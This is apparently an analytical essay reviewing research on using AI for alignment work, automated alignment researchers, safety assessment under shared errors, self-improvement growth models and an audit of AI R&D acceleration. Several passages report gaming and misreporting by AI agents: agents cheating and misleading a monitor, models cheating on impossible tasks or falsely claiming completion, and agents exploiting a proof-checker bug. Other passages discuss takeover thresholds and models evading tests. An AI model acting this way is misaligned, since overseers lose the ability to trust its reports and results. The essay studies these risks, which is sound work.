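Critics quoted in *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) call it an "ordering error" to use AI for alignment research, because people have to solve alignment before they can trust AI. Carlsmith answers that an AI needn't be aligned to be useful, provided that it has no way to take power. He describes a "sweet spot" of capability in which AI is good enough to radically improve people's ability to make AI safe, judge its risks and hold back its development, but can't disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken.

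This range may extend beyond the early stage and well into the transition, because a system past the danger threshold might be able to kill thousands of people and still be unable to take over. Better defences also raise the range's upper end. Carlsmith calls the region above it the "spicy zone", where AI could take power and people rely on it to choose not to.

Suppose, on the arbitrary scale of the earlier example, that AI becomes useful for safety research at 55 and able to take over at 70. If AI improves by 10 points a year, people have eighteen months to use it for safety research before it can take over, or six months at 30 points a year. Defences that raised the takeover threshold to 85 would double both periods. If the threshold stayed at 70 and AI became useful only at 75, there would be no such period.

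Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that there is no range of capability in which AI can do useful safety work but can't disempower humanity, that AI will pass through this range too quickly, or that people won't manage to get the useful work out of it in time. The first worry now looks wrong for some kinds of safety work. Anthropic's experiments show that mid-2026 models can do certain alignment tasks well, and nobody has produced evidence that those models could disempower humanity. METR thought the agents it examined early that year could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't defend it well.

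However, "radically improve" is a much higher standard than "do certain tasks well", and the lower end of the range depends on the task. For example, an AI that is very good at designing tests that a cunning model wouldn't recognise must know a great deal about how models recognise tests, which is most of what it would need to evade them itself. For this kind of work the range could be narrow or empty, and no published experiment has measured it.

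### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from problems where results can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten common alignment failures.

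For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the result went on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. The agents typically tried 150 to 200 methods per failure.

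Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the training had covered:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 30%. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

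| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
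| Social bias | Lets a person's group decide what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
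| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The gains carried over to a further benchmark that the agents never saw, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and held up fairly well under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to others. So before this approach can fix a failure, somebody has to think about it carefully enough to measure it in several ways.

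The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

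Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the agents constantly tested and revised their ideas and the people couldn't. The scoring added to the people's disadvantage, since an untested idea that happened to leave one benchmark unchanged got zero, and a researcher who had seen that result would have changed the idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was.

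Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* instead uses the result to argue for dividing the work, with AI finding promising methods and people refining them. The costs favour this division. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one human researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't show that the agents can do without human research, since they had all read the literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used one published technique.

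The experiment closest to the delegation plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

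That is a remarkable result for two and a half days' work, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, though the usual procedure must handle much more than ten failures. No one tested whether the improvement survives the extensive further training on other tasks that a real successor would get.

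A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The monitor and the agents were all the same model, Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model noticed in copies of itself. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour usually shows in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may differ.

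A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The first version claimed that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The later version says only that evaluations specified in advance determine this. The change is right because fallible humans chose the evaluations.

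### Alignment questions that nobody can check

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the work that has no score. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research and that nobody finds a way to align the next model, since in the second case people would at least know they had failed. They argue that even honest, diligent agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that was disastrously wrong.

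The argument starts from the premise that developers need an accurate overall probability that the next model is safe. This is hard to dispute. Benchmark results are useful, but someone still has to decide what they imply about a model that is about to receive a great deal of power.

The next premise is that people judge some of the necessary work badly. They can easily check a proof or whether code runs. They can also tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though that task has no clear criteria. The dangerous tasks are those that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues put two parts of a safety assessment in this group. The first is deciding how much a test reveals about situations too dangerous to test. For example, Chen and colleagues can show that a model now lies less on deception benchmarks, but not whether it would lie if it had a lot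 to gain and expected to get away with it. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

People make mistakes at such tasks too, so the argument needs a further premise, that AI's mistakes will be harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
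- AI makes errors that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under examination what the test is for.
- It produces a great deal of work, and reviewers hurry.
- Its arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.
- Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

I find this premise plausible but less secure than the others. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished a task. But people caught those errors, so they are poor evidence about the errors that people miss. A developer can also record every step of research done by AI and rerun the whole project, which is an advantage over human research.

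The last premise is that science can't correct these errors in its usual way. Physicists believed for decades that an aether carried light, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory went against it. Being wrong in the meantime wasn't dangerous. But a developer who wrongly believes that a very capable model is safe may discover the error only by deploying the model. The premise applies fully to late systems. If people can contain a system, they can discover and repair their mistakes, so it matters a lot how early the research begins.

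### How shared errors mislead

Suppose Agent N has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, the true risk is much higher than the papers suggest.

Let the chance of scheming be 20% before anyone reads the papers, and let each paper's result be twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, n of them multiply the odds in favour of safety by 2ⁿ. Now suppose that they share an assumption that has a probability q of being false, and that if it is false the results look equally good whether or not the model is scheming. The odds are then multiplied by only

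1 / (q + (1 − q) / 2ⁿ).

However large n becomes, this can't exceed 1/q. With q at 10%, the remaining chance of scheming is:

| Reassuring papers | Independent | Sharing one doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically none | 2.4% |

Someone who treats ten papers as independent underestimates the risk about a hundredfold, even though no paper overstates its own result. Another 90 papers hardly help. Because AI can write them very cheaply, people will be tempted to mistake a large amount of evidence for strong evidence. Money would be better spent on one study that tests the assumption the papers share.

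Using models from several developers would remove some shared errors, but not those that come from similar training data or from having the same people review all the work. Debate and nested oversight break a hard judgement into easier ones, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods have no good way of combining those judgements when their uncertainties are connected. The alternative is to train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that they become good at designing better tests. People would need to be able to recognise a better test to know whether this had worked.

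### The last alignment work that people do

Conitzer objects to the plan's end point, fully automated alignment research. He calls it almost a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work that people do. Once they have started the process and stepped back, the whole system, including its alignment researcher, either is aligned with humanity or isn't, so moving the problem into a special research AI doesn't remove it. He doubts that people can do this last piece of work well without a clear idea of the outcomes they are guarding against.

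Conitzer considers one possible exception, in which the system might consult faithful simulations of human beings. This would arguably amount to further human input, but nobody can make such simulations. An imperfect simulation would depend on a model of people that the AI had learned, and any AI that people had tried to align would presumably already have such a model. Conitzer doesn't object to getting some help from AI, and he thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if RSI went ahead regardless, but he considers relying on it a "Hail Mary".

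People could instead hand over alignment research gradually. At first, they can set the goals and judge the evidence while agents run experiments with clear results. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) suggests using this more checkable research to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest. If this works, people would know more about how to judge AI research by the time they had to delegate the harder parts, and Conitzer's last piece of work would be smaller and better prepared.

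I think this reply answers the objection to a sudden handover but only postpones the objection to a complete one. It also makes the last piece of human work harder to notice. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who led the work on *Safety Cases*, imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, as much as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. Human approval would then be a formality, and in Clymer's terms the developer would already have passed the buck to AI.

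Clymer gives two conditions under which deferring to AI would be safer than keeping people in charge. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters to the task, and they must be more trustworthy, meaning that they will keep behaving as safely as they did in tests. He expects the first condition to be fairly easy to check. A developer could, for example, leave two years of research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, which is that such a test covers only discoveries people have since recognised as correct. The worry is about questions where people don't recognise a correct answer.

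For the second condition, Clymer mainly argues that agents that start out safe, and aren't just pretending to be, will try to stay safe and will correct one another when they drift. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but leaves the bowl after a large one. He admits he doesn't know whether the comparison is accurate. As a second line of defence, he suggests having agents check one another so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do any damage.

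Both ideas require that the agents don't all go wrong together. Clymer acknowledges that if they are copies of one model, a single bad idea might spread through all of them, while a human overseer might have stayed unconvinced. He therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with each other than human failures are with AI failures. Today's practice of running thousands of copies of the same model is far from meeting this condition, so a developer that wanted to defer to AI on Clymer's terms would first have to train AI researchers that differ from one another.

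His standard is also relative. People leak secrets and overlook errors, so an AI could be safer than they are and still not be safe. The standard is a fair way to choose between human and AI researchers if the research has to go on, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to stop.

### What keeping pace would look like

Even if AI does excellent alignment research, that research could fall behind capability research, as Chen and colleagues worry. Their agents could try many methods because each took only half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days. If each trial took two days, five agents would need two months to run 150 trials, and OpenAI took only 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Capability research has slow experiments too, but it more often has a quick and reliable measure of success.

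*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing data can't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. It recommends that companies and outside organisations track, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how often AI subverts the people in charge of it. These figures would reveal neglect of safety research but not whether the research is succeeding, because a company could give half of its computing power to safety and still learn too little from it.

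A better test would be to hide faults and see whether the automated researchers find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose one version, in which an agent hides errors in a body of research and people try to catch them with the help of other agents. A developer could also hide faults in models, using faults for which the automated researchers have no benchmark, and repeat the test with every generation. The automated researchers would have to find and fix the faults before the planned release date and estimate how likely it was that any remained.

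Suppose the agents fix 18 of 20 deliberately hidden faults in one generation and 12 of 20 in the next. Safety work has then fallen behind, even if the agents wrote ten times as many papers in between. For safety work to be shown to keep pace, the share of faults fixed would have to hold steady over several generations as the models became more capable and the releases closer together. The researchers' stated probabilities would also have to match what the people who hid the faults knew was there. The result would still cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to hide.

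## How models predict the length of the transition

How much safety work people can do during the transition depends on how long it lasts. If finding an AI's hidden faults takes two months, people may have enough time when its successor is a year away, but not when it is two weeks away. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built relevant mathematical models of self-improvement. Most of these models describe how fast AI improves, but predicting the transition's length also requires defining when it begins and ends.

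### Months, generations and hours of attention

Calendar time is the obvious unit of length, but people can also count the generations of AI that pass, or the hours they spend examining them. Suppose that each overseer in three invented projects spends 30 hours a week on oversight:

| Transition | Generations | Overseers | Hours of attention | Hours per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 200 | 78,000 | 39,000 |
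| 2 years | 4 | 10 | 31,200 | 7,800 |
| 2 years | 50 | 20 | 62,400 | 1,248 |

The three-month transition is by far the shortest in calendar time, but its systems get the most human attention. The project with 50 generations takes two years, and its overseers have less than one person's working year to spend on each generation.

The right unit for measuring the transition's length depends on the danger. If each generation loses 5% of the good behaviour it inherits and nobody repairs the loss, about 90% remains after two generations but only 8% after 50, however many months they take. Passing a new law or running a long experiment takes calendar time. Understanding a successor's code takes hours of attention, which a developer can get more of by hiring people as well as by waiting.

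### A basic model of acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let I be all the research that anyone has done on it so far. The simplest model assumes that

A = Iʳ.

Here r is the returns to research, not the repair rate. It is the number of times the quality of the software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good.

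Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research in a month. To double A once more, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. If r is exactly 1, the growing difficulty and the growing speed cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time.

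Suppose the first doubling takes four months. That figure is only illustrative, and a different one would change all the lengths in proportion. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, would then take:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 58 months | 214 months |
| 1 | Same length | 4 months | 40 months |
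| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |

A fairly small change in r, from 0.7 to 1.2, cuts the total from almost eighteen years to about two. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is 37 months at r = 1.2 and just under 14 months at r = 2. Real software can't double infinitely many times, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it will. Researchers expect the model to stop matching reality at some earlier point, though it might fit well until then.

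### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) investigate whether AI could improve dramatically through software alone, by making better use of existing chips. This would avoid an objection that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often raise, that AI could hardly build better chips fast enough. Eth and Davidson conclude from past AI research that the feedback from AI improving its own software could overcome diminishing returns, which in the basic model means that r could be above 1.

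In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. These probabilities are judgements informed by a model, since the range of r is wide enough to produce anything from rapid fizzling to rapid explosion.

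*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but also finds that the estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It recommends targeted experiments instead of further analysis of the same historical data.

A later calibration puts r almost exactly on the borderline. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when progress is steady, the returns to research equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be a tripling each year, so r is about 1. But other estimates of software progress that they list range from 2.5 times a year at the frontier to 10 times. If research effort triples each year in every case, the basic model gives:

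| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Ten doublings, if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | about 80 months |
| 3 times | 1 | 40 months |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | about 28 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 | about 13 months |

The lower two of these estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, while the others cover all of development. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If spending on AI coding is already large, total effort has grown faster than they assume and r is lower. They don't know whether it is large, because the companies don't publish the figures.

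### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The basic model starts when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead assess how close the present process is to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This doesn't require fully autonomous RSI, since people could still do part of the work. Full automation wouldn't guarantee it either, because ideas may get harder to find.

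Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of software on AI capability > 1.

For the last of these, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Past results imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If returns to research are 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, or about 15% per point, to keep the loop from weakening with each round. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

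At 9%, the product is about 0.59, well short of 1. If the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, each doubling of the software would take about a third longer than the last. AI can still progress very fast with a product this low, but only because companies keep adding researchers and chips.

This result is useful, but the gap between 9% and 15% isn't a safe margin. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and the other figures stay the same, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, which is already below the current 9%. The 9% comes largely from people's own impressions of their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They also assume that better software raises capability in the same way as more training compute, which may not be true at every scale.

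Even if the condition is met, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training an AI takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%. Even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50%, so training can never become more than twice as efficient this way. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be much better at some parts of AI research than at others. A spurt that starts just before the danger threshold could still carry AI a long way past it.

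### The reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* approaches the same question as an epidemiologist might. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev's version measures how much further improvement a small improvement in AI leads to:

R = χa / σ.

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration into a successor, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and the effects of a small improvement die away over successive cycles. If the laboratory gets better at using what its AI produces, so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the effects grow, even if the AI itself hasn't changed.

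R does not measure how fast AI is improving. Adding researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing R, because AI then reaches both the gains and the harder problems sooner. A process that has just passed R = 1, where self-amplification starts, may look like ordinary progress for some time. Someone watching only benchmark scores could therefore raise a false alarm about a well-funded laboratory and miss the start of self-amplification in a slower one.

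The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research limits the speed of amplification. However much research a laboratory does, a small advantage grows by a factor of at most about R per cycle. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the advantage can double at most about once every six months. It can grow faster only if the delay shortens or R rises.

Measuring R inside a single laboratory can also give false reassurance. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each also passes on improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4. Neither would amplify its own improvements alone, but their combined R is 1.1. Improvements can spread between laboratories through published papers, hired researchers and shared tools. A rule that limits R in each laboratory separately could therefore let R for the whole industry exceed 1.

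### How long one turn of the loop takes

Delay matters even more in Ord's analysis. The basic model treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain in software immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, developers have to write the code, run the experiments and train the successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

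One proof shows that AI capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into that time and their gains add up without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. If the rounds shorten more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of a year, their total time grows without limit. Capability also can't become infinite in a finite time if every round takes at least some fixed time, even one second.

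Larger gains per generation can't make up for a generation time that falls too slowly. Ord describes one loop in which the gains become unimaginably large, but capability always remains finite because the generation time falls slightly too slowly. In another, the gains keep shrinking, but capability still becomes infinite because the generation time falls just fast enough.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. AI can rewrite its scaffolding in seconds, but improvements to pretraining take months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Repeatedly rewriting the scaffolding around the same model would probably soon stop helping. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the slower kinds of improvement could speed up. Ord accepts that they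 could become much faster, but expects the time they take to reach a minimum.

This rules out infinity, but it doesn't necessarily make the transition long. Take the basic model at r = 2, and let each new generation use all the research from the previous period at once:

| New generation | Time to pass ten doublings | Number of generations | Software gain from the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | 13 months | None separate | Not applicable |
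| Every month | 17 months | 17 | 9 times |
| Every three months | 21 months | 7 | 11 times |

Going from monthly to three-monthly generations lengthens the transition by four months but gives people ten fewer chances to examine a new model. The jumps between generations are also very large, and a safety margin that comfortably covers a doubling would not cover a model whose software is nine times as good as its parent's. So a longer generation time gives people more days to inspect each model, but that model may be much less familiar to them.

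Ord suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Progress would begin at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can manage, speed up as AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a much higher steady rate once that time reaches its minimum. It would finally level off as AI nears some limit. He also warns that progress doesn't have to accelerate forever to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and no faster, a decade of progress at the human rate would still happen every year.

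### What could slow the loop

Experiments are the most obvious obstacle to very fast research. If AI researchers spent 80% of a project thinking and writing code and 20% waiting for experiments, making the thinking and coding instant would speed up the project only fivefold. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

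Eth and Davidson's reply about efficiency also works well here. If better algorithms also let each experiment finish in a quarter of the time, the limit of five becomes 20. The result depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for instance by choosing one informative test instead of running fifty. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate this from the companies' past choices was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Such a survey would be inexpensive, but the managers would be guessing about a situation they had never been in.

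Hardware limits the loop in a different way, because companies need time to build factories, power stations and data centres. Burtsev gives an example in which the most advanced AI needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and available capacity grows by about 28% a year. If companies have twice the capacity that human-level AI needs when it arrives, building the rest takes almost 16 more years. If they have eight times that capacity, it takes about ten. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, the 16 years would shrink to a little over three. Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips, which creates another feedback loop.

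*From AGI to ASI* also considers whether AI will run out of good data to learn from. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. But developers can have a model use extra computing power on its answers, keep the good ones and train the next model on them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved in roughly this way. The rules of a game determine who has won, but even with extra computing power, somebody still has to judge whether a research strategy or a piece of political advice is good.

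Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. One counterargument is that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more chips and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This doesn't settle the question, because part of that growth comes from rising investment, which might not continue. Also, r already measures how quickly software research gets harder, so adjusting the basic model downward for the growing difficulty of research counts it twice.

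*From AGI to ASI* describes a more speculative limit, which it calls the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already developed. According to the paper, such a model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity if it had learned only from science before Newton. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observation and test them in the physical world, progress might slow to the speed of laboratory work. Even then, large groups of AIs at about human level could achieve much more than any one of them, so the barrier would not necessarily keep AI below the danger threshold.

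The difficulty of evaluating new AIs could also slow the loop. Developers need to tell whether a new AI is better, and the AI may find ways to score well without being better. *From AGI to ASI* describes a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If a self-improvement loop rewarded this kind of success, the AIs would mainly get better at cheating, and real progress might stall.

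This bottleneck holds back abilities that are hard to judge, such as assessing safety, more than those that are easy to score, such as hacking. It could therefore slow the research people need to reach the assurance threshold while doing little to delay the danger threshold.

### Where the transition begins and ends

Growth models become predictions about the transition only when somebody places both thresholds on their scale. Take the same ten doublings as before, and suppose that the transition covers either the first five or the last five:

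| r | Transition covers the first five doublings | Transition covers the last five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 months | 174 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 2 months |

If the distance between the thresholds stays the same, a later danger threshold makes the early stage longer. It also makes the transition shorter if progress accelerates, or longer if progress slows down. Even if r were known to be exactly 2, the transition could last either eleven months or two months.

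Burtsev's scenarios show how much depends on assumptions of this kind. He sets current AI at 0 and the limit of the present approach at 1, then puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level ability, at 0.5 and superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. He varies only the strength of the feedback, a:

| Feedback a | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
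| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

He chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and calls the other settings illustrative, so none of these lengths is a forecast. They show that stronger feedback can shorten the interval from AGI to ASI much more than the wait before it. With a at 0.5, that interval falls by 19 years even though R never reaches 1.

Nobody has measured where the thresholds should be, and moving one can matter as much as changing the feedback. Without feedback, Burtsev's formula for the time to reach level x is 24x / (1 − x) years. Putting superintelligence at 0.7 instead of 0.8 shortens the interval from 72 years to 32, and putting it at 0.9 lengthens the interval to 192 years.

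The danger and assurance thresholds aren't the same as AGI and ASI, since skill at hacking alone could make AI dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. A system's narrow skills could thus take it past the danger threshold before its broad skills were good enough to help people judge whether it was trustworthy. A forecasting model with a single scale for capability couldn't represent this difference and could greatly underestimate the length of the transition.

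The choice of scale can mislead people in other ways. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The average time between its failures might rise rapidly towards infinity while the share of tasks it gets right rises slowly towards 100%. Neither measure shows whether the system could do harder tasks. A steeply rising graph therefore doesn't by itself mean that AI is about to cross either threshold.

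If assurance instead depends on research that takes a fixed two years, the transition lasts two years whatever r is, but r determines how far AI gets in that time. Suppose the two years begin after the fifth doubling. At r = 0.7, the software would double between one and two more times. At r = 1, it would double six more times, making it 64 times as good. At r = 1.2 or above, software quality in the basic model reaches infinity before the two years are up, so in practice the software would reach whatever limit stops it before people finished the research.

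## How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Growth models need measurements of how fast AI development is moving, but the companies that build the most capable AI keep most of theirs private. Anthropic let METR examine its figures between August and October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. METR did not find that Claude can build its own successors.

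### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for just over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs and included some fifteen interviews. METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and its spending on running AI agents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

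By the main measurement, AECI (Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index), Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore improved about as much in the last year as in the previous two.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only how precisely each model's score is known, not which models METR included. The estimate also depends on how the index converts the tasks a model solves into points. If the hardest tasks are treated as much harder than the rest, solving a few more of them counts as a large advance. With other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

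When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks is around twice what it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

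The unreleased models make a large difference to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old rate. The newer models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they are also the reason METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

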